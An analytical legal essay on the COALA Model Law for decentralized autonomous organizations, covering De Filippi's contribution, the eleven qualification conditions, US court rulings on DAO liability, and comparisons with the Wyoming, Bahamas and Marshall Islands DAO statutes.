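# Primavera De Filippi and the COALA Model Law for Decentralized Autonomous Organizations

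## The problem the Model Law addresses and De Filippi's part in it

The Model Law for Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) is a template statute for legislatures, published in June 2021 by the Coalition of Automated Legal Applications (COALA), an international working group of lawyers and technologists. It has no legal force of its own. DAOs are groups that coordinate and hold assets through rules written into software on a blockchain, and most have never registered with any state. A state that enacted the Model Law would treat an unregistered DAO as a legal person and shield its members from its debts if the DAO met eleven technical and governance conditions. Primavera De Filippi, a legal scholar at the French national research centre CNRS and at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, is one of the text's eleven named contributors.

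### How a DAO works

A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers. On a permissionless blockchain, such as Ethereum, anyone may transact and help to produce new blocks of entries. Ethereum can also store programs, called smart contracts, which run as written when their conditions are met. Despite the name, a smart contract need not be a legal contract. A token is a record on the ledger that can stand for an asset, a vote or another right. Tokens that carry votes are called governance tokens.

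Suppose thirty translators in nine countries want to commission and sell translated software manuals. One of them writes a smart contract and deploys it on Ethereum. Each translator sends it cryptocurrency worth $2,000 and receives 100 governance tokens, so the contract holds a treasury of $60,000 that no single person can spend. A member who wants to pay a designer $1,500 submits a proposal on the blockchain with the amount and the designer's address. The others have a week to vote with their tokens. If most of the votes favour the payment, the contract sends the money without anyone's signature or a bank's approval. The translators can also change the rules by voting for new code.

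Real DAOs have handled far larger sums. Florence Guillaume and Sven Riva, two of the Model Law's contributors, counted nearly 200 active DAOs with about $14 billion in assets in January 2022. They gave these figures in a post for the LexTech Institute, a research centre that Guillaume founded.

### What it lacks in law

The code handles the translators' dealings with one another well enough, as long as everything happens on the blockchain. But to rent an office or sue the designer for work that never arrived, they need legal personality, the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. A company normally acquires it by registering. The translators did not register, so it is unclear who would be the tenant or the plaintiff. COALA's announcement of the project, which survives in P2P Foundation's *DAO Model Law*, listed these limitations and added that people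 who collaborate through a DAO might face "unknown and unlimited liability".

In *Model Law for Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)*, Choi, De Filippi and colleagues treat entity shielding as the core purpose of legal personality. Entity shielding keeps members' personal creditors away from the organization's assets. If a member defaults on her mortgage, for example, her bank cannot take money from the organization's treasury. Limited liability is a separate protection that keeps the organization's creditors away from members' other property, so members risk only what they committed to the organization.

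The second protection matters most when something goes badly wrong. Suppose an error in a manual wrecks a customer's machinery and a court awards $400,000. If the translators were shareholders in a company, the customer could ordinarily collect only the $60,000 in the treasury. If they are partners in a general partnership, each is liable for the whole debt, and the customer can pursue any of them for the remaining $340,000. In the United States, people can become general partners just by carrying on a business together for profit, without signing or filing anything. Bits of Blocks, in a note on the COALA project, identified this danger for anyone who takes part in a DAO.

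### What US courts have made of unregistered DAOs

The danger was mostly hypothetical when the Model Law came out. It is less so now.

The first of the main cases began with bZeroX LLC, a company whose platform let users bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 the company handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, alleged that the founders expected the change to put the platform out of regulators' reach. In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its two founders and, on the same facts, sued the DAO. According to the law firm Skadden's *CFTC Settles Claims* (2022), the agency argued that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association whose members were the token holders who had voted. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented.

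Even delivering the lawsuit was difficult, because the DAO had no office and its members were anonymous. The CFTC posted the papers in a help chat box and an online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this, partly because the agency was suing the DAO and not each token holder, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum Chat Box* (2022). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023) notes that Orrick treated the matter as one of "first impression", meaning that no court had yet settled it.

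Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO against the CFTC. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* gives as a reason that anyone who appeared risked being identified as a member, and might then be personally liable. Judge Orrick therefore entered a default judgment in June 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) holds that, on the facts alleged, Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association under state and federal law, and so could be sued under the Commodity Exchange Act. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the website taken down.

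That judgment was against the DAO alone. The CFTC's separate administrative order found the founders personally liable for debts arising from the DAO's violations because they were members of it, as the CFTC (2023) noted when it announced the court's decision. Its enforcement director called the decision precedent-setting. Lawyers who spoke to Blockworks were less enthusiastic, with some reason, because a court entering a default judgment takes the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts as true. Four industry groups had filed briefs against the CFTC's theory, so the judge did hear objections, but no defendant challenged the evidence.

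Private plaintiffs have instead called the same DAO a general partnership. In March 2023 a federal court in southern California accepted that it might be one and let users who had lost cryptocurrency in a phishing attack go ahead with a negligence claim against it. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes the case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, as apparently the first in which a court examined a DAO's status under state law in any depth.

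*Samuels v. Lido DAO* extended the argument to wealthy investors. Lido DAO runs a staking service, which pools ether, Ethereum's currency, from many holders and uses it to validate transactions for a reward. A buyer of Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures, alleging that the tokens were unregistered securities. JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* sets out the defences. An affiliated company responded for Lido that it was only autonomous software and could not be sued, while the investors argued that it was not a partnership. On 18 November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both positions. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports his ruling that the complaint adequately alleged a general partnership under California law, and that investors who had "meaningfully participated" in governance might be liable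 as partners. Robot Ventures was dismissed from the case, and the other three firms remained defendants.

Chhabria decided only that the claim could proceed, and *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that it could still fail. If it succeeds, according to the same post, people who later buy governance tokens might take on an organization's old liabilities along with voting rights.

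Under the CFTC's theory, voting makes a token holder a member, and in *Lido*, active participation made the investors possible partners. A translator who reads every proposal and votes is therefore at greater risk of liability than one who buys tokens and forgets about them, which gives the thirty translators an incentive not to participate.

### How COALA drafted the text

COALA had been at work for some years before any of these rulings. Constance Choi and Anuj Das Gupta ran a drafting workshop at Devcon 5, the Ethereum developers' conference, in October 2019. The workshop description, in Choi and Das Gupta's *COALA Workshop*, already contains the main idea that governments would recognize DAOs that had certain technical features and gave minimum guarantees of soundness, oversight and accountability, without anyone having to incorporate in a particular place. The organizers expressly distinguished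 this from the approach of Vermont and Malta, which had created new corporate forms for DAOs to register under.

COALA announced the project on 19 December 2019, according to an unsigned summary titled *DAO Model Law*, and published the text eighteen months later. In June 2021, according to the LexTech Institute, COALA asked legal experts and blockchain users for comments "in order to finalize" the text and held an open webinar on 23 June. Guillaume and Riva still described the text as being in consultation in January 2022.

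The text lists eleven contributors. Besides De Filippi, they are Choi, from the Devcon workshop; Guillaume and Riva, both of the University of Neuchâtel; Morshed Mannan, who later wrote with De Filippi on alegality; and Rick Dudley, Silke Noa Elrifai, Fatemeh Fannizadeh, Andrea Leiter, Greg McMullen and Ori Shimony. The list is alphabetical, so De Filippi's second place in it does not show how much she wrote, and the text does not credit any article or comment to a particular person. She was not one of the two listed speakers at the Devcon workshop. The Model Law is not hers alone, but parts of it closely match what she has published under her own name.

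By 2021 De Filippi had a long record in the field. She and the lawyer Aaron Wright had written *Blockchain and the Law* (2018), a book on how far code can replace legal rules, and in 2019 she won a European Research Council grant to study blockchain governance. Her work overlaps with the Model Law most clearly in the definition of a DAO and the word "alegal".

### The definition of a DAO

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021), an academic glossary entry published in April 2021, two months before the Model Law, defines a DAO as a blockchain-based system that lets people coordinate and govern themselves through self-executing rules on a public blockchain, with governance that is independent of central control. Article 3(7) of the Model Law puts the same elements in more legal terms. It describes smart contracts on a permissionless blockchain that implement governance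 rules allowing many actors to coordinate in a decentralized way.

In their glossary entry, Hassan and De Filippi observed that nobody had agreed whether a DAO's governance had to be decentralized or only the blockchain underneath it. A statute has to settle that question, and Choi and colleagues chose a middle course, which they call technical decentralization. No single account may control the code, but one holder may own most of the votes. The translator's DAO would fail this definition if she had kept a master key to the contract she wrote, but it would most likely pass if she had bought 60% of the tokens.

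Hassan and De Filippi reported a "common understanding" that an autonomous DAO could not be a legal person, because personhood required identified people who were responsible for what the entity did. They described this view without endorsing it, and the Model Law rejects it outright.

### Alegality

Conduct is alegal, roughly, when the law does not yet cover it and so it cannot be classed as either legal or illegal. In their preamble, Choi and colleagues call unregistered DAOs alegal because existing law does not encompass some of what happens on a public blockchain, and because no state can shut such a network down by acting within its own borders. They add that legislators can extend the law to cover DAOs, and they present the Model Law as a way to do so.

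De Filippi developed the idea of alegality with Mannan, a fellow contributor, and the philosopher Wessel Reijers in a 2022 article in *Policy and Society*. They trace the word's use in the blockchain world to Gavin Wood, a co-founder of Ethereum, who in 2014 likened decentralized systems to forces of nature. They reject that comparison because people build and govern these systems, and draw instead on the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, who argues that every legal order sets boundaries on who ought to do what, where and when, and that an alegal act calls one of those boundaries into question. They add the concept of "alegality by design", meaning that a technology's architecture can make such acts possible.

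Their main example is TheDAO, an investment fund that raised $150 million on Ethereum in one month in 2016. An attacker exploited a flaw in its code and drained more than $60 million. Some users called this theft, while others said the attacker had only done what the code allowed. TheDAO had no registered seat and most of its investors were pseudonymous, so a court order to return the money would have been very hard to enforce. Ethereum's users got the funds back by changing the blockchain's software.

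The article came out in February 2022, after the Model Law, and mentions it only in a footnote, as one example of an attempt to give DAOs legal personality. It therefore cannot establish who brought the concept into the drafting. The article also presents the task as harder than the preamble does. Choi and colleagues say their method brings new technology into existing law without large-scale reform. De Filippi and her co-authors argue that recognizing an entity that no national law created would upset a basic assumption about artificial persons and require significant change across several legal orders.

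The Californian rulings weaken the claim that the law has no way to recognize a DAO. Orrick and Chhabria both found an existing legal category that fit, though not one the members would have chosen. The drafters were more accurate about enforcement. Orrick ordered the removal of Ooki DAO's website partly because that might be the only way to give the injunction any effect.

### Functional and regulatory equivalence

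The drafters rely on two arguments from purpose to bring DAOs inside the law. Under the first, functional equivalence, a new means can satisfy an existing legal rule. Their example is the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, adopted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) in 1996, which treats electronic documents as equivalent to paper ones. An electronic signature can likewise replace a handwritten one. Choi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to shares, arguing that if a share recorded on a blockchain counts as valid title, legislators need no separate law for "tokenized" shares.

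Regulatory equivalence goes further. Here the technology does not do what the rule requires, and the argument is that it achieves the rule's purpose anyway. (In trade and finance the phrase usually means something else, namely that one country accepts another's regulation as good enough.) The test has three steps:

1. Identify the policy objective of the regulation.
2. Work out which processes and procedures could fulfil that objective.
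3. Assess how a particular technology could achieve it through those processes.

Company registration is the drafters' main example. They argue that its objective is publicity and reliability, so that outsiders can find out that an organization exists and trust what they find. Deploying a smart contract is not registration, since no official receives a filing, but a public blockchain could serve the same objective because its records are open to all and hard to alter. The DAO deploys its contract there with the relevant data and announces the address so that anyone can check it. Choi and colleagues conclude that the objectives are "fully achieved". Guillaume and Riva make the same argument using the Swiss commercial register, where a company limited by shares acquires legal personality on entry.

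"Fully" overstates the equivalence, which is strongest for the DAO's code and transactions and weaker for the people behind them. Anyone can verify that a program is at a given address and see every payment it has made, but they can't verify in the same way a statement about the outside world stored there, such as the name of the person who answers for the organization. The drafters themselves say that registers are reliable because people trust public authorities, and a blockchain offers a different sort of assurance.

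De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers apply the same two concepts to a different example. If regulators require audits so that lenders can judge a borrower's creditworthiness, a smart contract that holds full collateral might serve the same purpose by removing the risk of default. They would let regulators first test such claims in "sandboxes", which are controlled trials with temporary exemptions from the rules. Under the Model Law, legislators would instead accept the equivalence in advance for every DAO that meets its conditions.

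Accounts of the Model Law differ on how novel it is. UNCITRAL's *Exploratory work on decentralized autonomous organizations* (2026), a review of DAO laws around the world, presents it as an alternative to creating a standalone legal regime. Guillaume and Riva, who helped to write the Model Law, say it offers DAOs "a unique legal regime" that breaks away from existing company forms. Each description is partly right, because the Model Law takes its purposes from company law but not its route to legal personality. In a footnote, Choi and colleagues criticize Malta and Wyoming for creating new kinds of registered DAO, an approach they think takes too little account of blockchain's technical and cross-border character.

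## How a DAO becomes a legal person under the Model Law and in Wyoming

Article 2 of the Model Law gives a qualifying DAO legal personality, with the powers of an ordinary company. The DAO is then legally separate from its Members, the people or other DAOs with governance rights in it. The thirty translators' DAO could therefore sign an office lease itself. Under Article 2(3), the landlord could not escape the lease by arguing that the DAO had no power to rent offices. Choi and colleagues urge every enacting state to adopt the same criteria, since a DAO might otherwise be a legal person in one country but not another.

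Article 2 of the Model Law, headed "Legal Personality", deems a qualifying DAO to be a legal entity. This is hard to reconcile with UNCITRAL's 2026 review, where UNCITRAL at one point describes the Model Law as intentionally avoiding defining DAOs as legal persons and aiming only at similar effects. The Model Law is unusual in how a DAO acquires legal personality.

### The eleven conditions

A DAO qualifies as a legal person if it meets all eleven conditions in Article 4(1) of the Model Law at the same time. Most of them replace something company law requires of founders. Choi and colleagues start from Jeremy Bentham's question about strangers, "Who are you, with whom I have to deal?"

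A company is identified by a distinctive name, a number and an entry in a business register, which usually also names at least one director. Under the Model Law, a DAO must instead run on a permissionless blockchain and have a unique public address through which anyone can follow its activity. The address serves as the DAO's name unless it has publicly adopted another. The DAO does not have to name anyone in place of a director, because the drafters treat pseudonymity as one of the things DAOs are meant to preserve.

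The DAO must also publish all its code in open-source form, and the code must have passed a security review. According to UNCITRAL's review, the Model Law does not require open-source licensing, but Article 3(24) adopts the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which is about licence terms. The security review can be a professional audit with a public report and no significant risks outstanding, combined with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It can also be a mathematical proof that the security-critical parts of the code work as intended, or any other process recognized as meeting the same standard.

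In many countries the founders of a limited company must state its share capital, partly so that creditors can judge whether it will pay its debts. Choi and colleagues argue that a blockchain provides this information automatically, since anyone who can read it can see the DAO's funds and tokens. Few people can read a blockchain, so Choi and colleagues require both the security review and a graphical interface, such as a website, where a layperson can see the key figures, every transaction and any restrictions on redeeming tokens. The designer could use it to check that the translators have $60,000 before accepting their job. She could not see their unpaid rent or a $400,000 claim against them, because neither has to appear on the blockchain.

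A DAO's By-Laws, written in plain language, take the place of a company's articles of association. Few people can read the code that already contains the rules, so the drafters ask for a "one-to-one" version in words. The DAO may redact the By-Laws where necessary to protect a Member's or Participant's privacy.

The drafters say a company's registered office has two main functions. It gives courts and creditors somewhere to send papers, and it helps determine which country's law governs the company. To serve the first function, the Model Law requires a DAO to publish a way for a layperson to contact it. Every Member and every Administrator (someone with power to take particular decisions for the DAO) must be able to read the messages. To serve the second, the DAO must name one dispute resolution system that binds the DAO, its Members and its Participants, and one for disputes with third parties.

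The contact rule would have helped the CFTC in the Ooki DAO case, when the agency resorted to serving papers through a help chat box. Choi and colleagues want courts to accept service through whatever channel a DAO has published, and suggest a secure website that returns a cryptographically signed acknowledgement. They also say no single Member should be able to delete a message. But the rule doesn't require any particular person to reply. The dispute system that substitutes for a governing law is weaker still, because it determines who will decide a case but not necessarily which law applies.

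### What the decentralization test protects

The remaining two conditions concern governance. A DAO must have at least one Member at all times, and its governance must be technically decentralized. Company law has no such decentralization rule, so one person can usually own and run a company alone. Choi and colleagues think that organizations with centralized governance, including those on blockchains that admit only approved parties, do not need a new legal framework.

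Suppose the translators keep their $60,000 in an account with a single private key, which their treasurer holds. They vote on each payment in a chat group, and for two years the treasurer has paid exactly what the group approved. This arrangement fails the test because the drafters expressly exclude a contract under a single-key account, even if a vote held off the blockchain determines what the keyholder does.

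Suppose instead that a smart contract releases the money after a token vote, and that one translator has bought 70% of the tokens. This DAO would most likely pass, although it is arguably less democratic than the treasurer's group. The treasurer's colleagues get what they vote for, whereas the majority holder can propose paying herself the entire $60,000 and win by 70% to 30%, unless the code sets a threshold above 70%, which the Model Law does not require.

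The drafters exclude the single key because its holder can "unilaterally affect the operation" of the contract, but someone with 70% of the votes can do that too, so this reason does not quite separate the two cases. The treasurer, or a thief with a copy of the key, could empty the account in a minute without warning. The majority holder has to put a proposal through the contract, where everyone can see it. If the code allows a week for voting, the others have a week to object or try to leave. Her power also shrinks if she sells tokens, without any change to the code. The test therefore protects members mainly from people who ignore the rules, and gives them little protection from a majority holder.

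The reason for stopping there is practical. Anyone with the right skills can tell from the code whether one key controls a treasury, but the code doesn't reveal whether ten addresses with 7% of the tokens each belong to ten people or to one.

The Bahamas' *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations Act, 2026* requires a DAO to have "sufficient decentralisation", judged against the registrar's guidance, and measures to stop one person or a group of related persons from gathering too many governance tokens. If that happens anyway, the DAO must notify the registrar immediately and explain how it will decentralize. To support these rules, every DAO must keep a register of token holders' wallet addresses and have procedures for verifying them. A rule of this kind might catch the 70% holder, but it would considerably reduce the pseudonymity that the Model Law is meant to preserve.

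### Who decides that a DAO has qualified

Under Article 4(3) of the Model Law, a DAO that meets the conditions and announces that it has done so has "conclusive evidence" of its recognition, without a certificate, registration or decision by an official. The objection is that nobody checks whether the conditions have been met. A DAO with a worthless audit can make the same announcement as a sound one, and a supplier may be unable to tell them apart.

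Under the Model Law, a DAO's announcement proves nothing on its own, because a court would first have to find that the DAO had met all eleven conditions. That gives outsiders some protection against false claims, but it leaves "conclusive" with little of its usual meaning. In the Bahamas, by contrast, the registrar's certificate is itself conclusive evidence that a DAO has complied with the Act.

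The translators would not know whether their DAO protected them until someone brought a claim against it. Lawyers for the customer with the $400,000 claim would have good reason to look for a condition that the DAO had failed to meet, such as By-Laws that a layperson could not follow or an audit that left a serious risk unresolved. If they found one, the DAO might not be a legal person, and the translators could be back in a general partnership.

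The drafters' reply is the Accreditation Authority, a public or private body that an enacting state may authorize to monitor whether DAOs still meet the conditions. A DAO may also ask such a body to confirm its compliance. This would be useful to a cautious DAO, and a specialist body could probably judge code better than a company registrar. But no state has to create one and no DAO has to consult it. Article 4 also gives its confirmation no legal effect, so a court could presumably disagree with it. If the confirmation were conclusive, the reply would be much stronger, but the process would then be close to registration.

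### Disputes with outsiders

The Model Law provides for dispute systems that run on a blockchain and whose decisions would have the same status as international arbitral awards. Choi and colleagues concede that no such system met minimum standards of due process when they wrote, and that none was likely to in the foreseeable future. They therefore exempt disputes with third parties from those standards "for the time being".

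The drafters' defence is that anyone who makes an agreement with a DAO should learn beforehand which system applies and that it may fall short of a court's standards, and can then refuse to deal. They call this "participant beware". They also require final decisions to be published with personal details removed. The defence is reasonable for the designer, who can read the terms before taking a $1,500 job, but it doesn't help a factory worker who is injured because of an error in one of the translators' manuals and never chose to deal with the DAO.

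It isn't clear that the system would bind the worker. Article 4 makes the system for internal disputes binding on the DAO, its Members and its Participants, but has no equivalent wording for third parties. But the Model Law defines a Participant as anyone other than a Member who interacts with a DAO or holds its tokens, so an ordinary customer might be one. The comparison with arbitration may help people in this position. Courts can generally refuse to recognize an international award against someone who had no fair chance to present a case, and a decision with the same status should be open to the same challenge.

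### Whether a DAO needs any people

The one Member a DAO must have can be another DAO. It can also be a company, because the Model Law's definition of a person includes companies and other bodies. No article expressly requires a human being. If two DAOs held all of each other's governance tokens and software cast the votes, both would apparently satisfy the membership condition.

The Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022*, which lets DAOs register as limited liability companies, closes this gap. The registrar can order the dissolution of a DAO that is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Each DAO must also file a report when it forms and every year afterwards, giving the names, addresses, passport numbers and wallets of everyone with 25% or more of the membership interests or votes. If nobody has that much, the report must give these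 details for whoever actually controls the DAO.

UNCITRAL's review presents the dissolution rule as a safeguard against fully autonomous or ownerless organizations, but does not mention that Wyoming has it too. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) added nearly identical words to the state's DAO statute, and Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-114* (2026) shows them still in the code. In Wyoming, any interested party can ask a court to dissolve a DAO because no natural person controls it, and the court must do so if it finds this is true. Neither statute defines control. If a DAO has ten thousand small token holders, none of whom can decide a vote alone, it presumably satisfies the rule because they control it together, but the wording could be read differently.

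### Wyoming's DAO LLC

Wyoming's main legal form for DAOs is a type of limited liability company. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, in force since July 2021, someone creates a DAO LLC by filing articles of organization with the secretary of state. The company needs only one member, and the person who files need not be a member. The articles must state that the company is a DAO, and its name must show this too, for instance by ending in "DAO LLC". The company must give prominent notice that members' rights may differ from those in other companies, including their rights to sell their interests or withdraw. It must also keep a registered agent in Wyoming and provide a public identifier for any smart contract directly used to run it.

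UNCITRAL's account of this statute covers only the 2021 text, which allowed a DAO to be "algorithmically managed", meaning run by a smart contract instead of its members. The 2022 act abolished that category. According to Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-109* (2026), members now manage a DAO either alone or together with its smart contracts, all of which must be modifiable. The 2022 act also gave founders who leave out the contract identifier thirty days to supply it. If they don't, the secretary of state must dissolve the DAO. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023) clarified that the identifier can be a web link, a contract address or something similar.

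None of these Wyoming rules requires decentralization, open-source code or an audit. The translators with the single-key treasury fail the Model Law's test, but they could form a DAO LLC as long as they used upgradable contracts. A DAO whose code nobody can change could qualify under the Model Law but not in Wyoming.

Article 4 leaves open whether the plain-language rules or the code prevails when they disagree. In Wyoming, the smart contract overrides the articles on most matters. The Marshall Islands copied much of Wyoming's statute but reversed this rule, so its certificate of formation overrides the code.

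### The DUNA

Wyoming's second form is much closer to the Model Law. The *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, for groups of at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose. The members must agree to come under the act, either in writing or through conduct from which a court can infer their agreement, but they need not file anything to form the association. A DUNA is legally separate from its members in contract and tort, and can own property and go to court in its own name.

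A DUNA must have a nonprofit purpose, but it can run a profitable business if it uses the profits for that purpose. It can pay members reasonable compensation for services, which may include voting, but it cannot pay them dividends. The translators would need seventy more members to form a DUNA. They could then pay themselves for translating manuals but could not divide the money left at the end of the year.

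Wyoming's DUNA act sets no technical test comparable to the Model Law's. A DUNA may use a public or private ledger and need not appoint an agent to receive legal papers. If it has no agent, a plaintiff can serve an administrator or, if that is impossible, a member.

A DUNA has no certificate of formation, so, like a DAO under the Model Law, it can have difficulty proving that it meets the legal requirements. It needs at least 100 members, but 100 blockchain addresses may belong to far fewer people. Falling short now has milder consequences, at least for a DUNA that once had enough members. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), in force since July 2026, automatically converts a DUNA that drops below 100 members into an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association unless the DUNA's own rules provide otherwise.

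| | Model Law | Wyoming DAO LLC | Wyoming DUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing needed to form | None | Articles of organization | None |
| Minimum membership | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Purpose | Commercial or noncommercial | Any lawful purpose | Nonprofit |
| Technology | Permissionless blockchain; open, audited code; technical decentralization | Upgradable contracts with a public identifier | Public or private ledger |
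| Human involvement | Members may be companies or DAOs | At least one natural person in control | Members may be companies or other entities |
| Receiving legal papers | Published contact channel | Registered agent in Wyoming | Agent optional |

### The argument over registration

The statutes partly support the drafters' complaint that registered forms neglect the cross-border character of blockchains. Wyoming's secretary of state cannot issue a certificate of authority to a DAO formed elsewhere, and the Bahamas requires applicants to declare that they have no current DAO registration abroad and will not seek one. Translators in nine countries would have to choose one place to register their DAO. Under the Model Law, the same eleven facts would make it a legal person in every enacting state. In other states it would have to rely on the general rules by which courts recognize foreign entities,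 which a judge may find easier to apply to a company with a registration certificate than to a DAO with no home state. The complaint also predates the DUNA, a Wyoming form that does not require registration.

A public register gives outsiders information that a blockchain may not. The Bahamian register, which anyone can view online, lists each DAO's name, address, website and governing document. It also names a responsible person, who is accountable for the DAO's activities and must be a Bahamian resident or a locally registered entity. Before approving a DAO, the registrar must be satisfied that it is secure and decentralized enough. DAOs must normally provide evidence of a smart contract audit every year.

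A Wyoming filing makes it easy to establish that a DAO exists as a company and when it began. A landlord considering the translators' application for an office could check both in a few minutes. Under the Model Law, she would have to satisfy herself about an audit, a set of By-Laws and the control of a smart contract before she could be confident that the DAO was a legal person able to rent the office. The Wyoming filing is no evidence that the software is safe, however, because the state's DAO statute does not require the secretary of state to examine the code.

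## Who is liable and what happens when the code changes or fails

A DAO that qualifies under the Model Law is liable for its own debts. Under Article 5, Members owe only the tokens they have committed to it. If the DAO runs out of money, they owe nothing more, even for unpaid wages or taxes. Each of the thirty translators put in $2,000, so each can ordinarily lose no more than that.

Article 5(4) leaves Members liable for their own wrongful acts. If one translator's careless error wrecks the customer's machinery, the customer may still be able to sue her for $400,000, but cannot sue the other twenty-nine for her mistake. Article 5(3) makes a second exception for Members who vote to defy a judgment.

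### Who counts as a Member

Under Article 7, people normally become Members when governance tokens arrive at their blockchain address. Customers who keep tokens on a centralized exchange do not, because they usually have only a claim against the exchange. Choi and colleagues give the example of a fight in March 2020 over the Steemit platform. Exchanges including Binance, Poloniex and Huobi used their customers' deposits to help replace the operators who secured its blockchain with one controlled by Justin Sun, the founder of Tron.

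In an airdrop, a DAO sends free tokens to addresses whose owners did not ask for them and cannot refuse them. Article 7(2)(b) therefore makes recipients Members only once they use the tokens, for example by voting, submitting a proposal or transferring them. Including transfers is odd, because it treats people who send unwanted tokens away as having acknowledged ownership. If recipients must claim the tokens themselves, as in a "merkledrop", the Model Law does not count the distribution as an airdrop.

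Under Article 7(4), however, the whole article does not apply to airdrops, which contradicts the rule just described. Without Article 7, a court would have only the general definition in Article 3, which makes anyone with governance rights a Member, even someone who has never noticed the tokens. The commentary makes clear that the drafters did not want anyone to become a Member involuntarily, and a court would probably follow it. Being a Member would make little difference to someone who ignores the tokens, because that person has promised no contribution and cast no vote.

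### Why Members have limited liability

The drafters rely partly on the usual argument for limited liability in companies. Small shareholders cannot control managers, so making them pay for managers' actions seems harsh. If people can lose only their stake, they also take more business risks and can invest in several companies without watching each one closely.

The argument specific to DAOs is stronger. When each member is liable for the whole of a debt, each member's risk depends on how rich the others are. If the wealthiest translator sold her tokens to a student with no savings, creditors would have one fewer person worth suing, and the other members would face more risk. Choi and colleagues think DAOs would then need a rule like the one in general partnerships, where every member must consent to a sale. That would be unworkable for a DAO with thousands of pseudonymous members.

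They also doubt that unlimited liability would help creditors much, because creditors might have to pursue many people in different countries and would tend to choose whoever was richest or easiest to reach. The *Lido* plaintiff, for example, named four investment firms out of all the DAO's token holders.

### Tort victims and the missing minimum capital

Article 6 requires no minimum capital. The drafters think minimum capital rules, which are meant to protect creditors, do so badly. Founders can pay the money in and soon take it out as a salary or a loan, and the sums are typically too small to cover serious claims. Lenders look at cash flow and security instead. Since the *Centros* judgment of 1999, founders in the European Union have also been able to avoid one country's minimum by registering in another.

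A DAO with almost nothing in its treasury could take on dangerous work, distribute the profits and leave anyone it injured uncompensated. Choi and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that multinational corporations regularly shift risks in this way, that everyone can see what a DAO owns, and that a DAO may set aside reserves or buy insurance. They name Nexus Mutual as an early sign of an insurance market, but concede that cover suited to DAOs was "prohibitively expensive".

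The fact that multinationals do the same thing hardly justifies it. Visible assets help a lender, who can charge more interest or refuse the loan, but not someone like the injured factory worker, who had no reason to inspect the translators' treasury beforehand. Insurance or a reserve fund would help, but both are voluntary, and a DAO that means to take risks at other people's expense is the least likely to pay for them. The drafters cite the scholars Robert Rhee and Abraham Singer, who have advocated a bond in exchange for limited liability. A compulsory bond would answer the objection better, though it would keep out some of the small DAOs that the drafters want to admit.

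### Refusing to pay a judgment

If a DAO refuses to comply with an enforceable judgment, Article 5(3) makes the Members who voted against compliance liable for the money ordered, "in proportion to their share of governance rights in the DAO". For example, suppose a court orders a DAO with four Members to pay $1,000,000. A and B vote to refuse, C votes to pay and D abstains, so the DAO does not pay. C and D owe nothing, but the article can be read in two ways, which give different amounts for A and B.

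| Member | Share of votes | Position | Owes if shares are of all votes | Owes if shares are only among refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Refuse | $400,000 | $666,667 |
| B | 20% | Refuse | $200,000 | $333,333 |
| C | 25% | Pay | $0 | $0 |
| D | 15% | Abstain | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 100% | | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |

Counting all votes is closer to the wording, because A holds 40% of the governance rights in the DAO. But no Member would then owe the remaining $400,000, although the DAO itself still would. If only the refusers' votes count, the people who chose to defy the court cover the entire judgment, which fits the purpose better.

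Suppose the DAO has only $300,000 left. If it pays the creditor all $300,000, the creditor is still $700,000 short, but no Member owes the rest. Choi and colleagues confirm in their commentary that Members are liable only for "an outright refusal", not for what the DAO cannot afford. But if the DAO refuses to pay anything, A owes at least $400,000, because the article bases liability on the sum the court ordered, not on what the DAO could have paid. A therefore has a strong reason to let the DAO pay.

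A can also avoid liability more simply by not voting. If the By-Laws require half of all votes for a valid decision and only C votes, the proposal to pay fails with 25%. The DAO has then not paid, even though nobody voted against compliance. A court might treat this as a refusal by the DAO, but it could not hold any Member liable under Article 5(3).

Members could also take the money out before the judgment. The Model Law does not restrict distributions, and the drafters mention with approval the "ragequit" feature of some DAOs, which lets a dissatisfied Member leave immediately and take a proportional share of the on-chain funds. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of entity shielding, which they say usually includes rules against owners withdrawing their share at will. The Model Law has no rule of its own that lets creditors recover assets a debtor has moved out of their reach,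 but many legal systems do, and Article 19 fills gaps in the Model Law from the enacting state's general law on business organizations.

### The missing fraud exception

According to the executive summary, Members can lose their limited liability for fraud as well as for failing to obey awards or court orders. Article 5 does not mention fraud. The commentary on Article 5 cites Article 5(3) twice in one sentence, once as a "veil piercing option" and once as the rule against refusing to pay, as though these were separate provisions. (Piercing the veil means setting limited liability aside so that creditors can pursue the owners.) The most likely explanation is that a fraud clause was lost during drafting.

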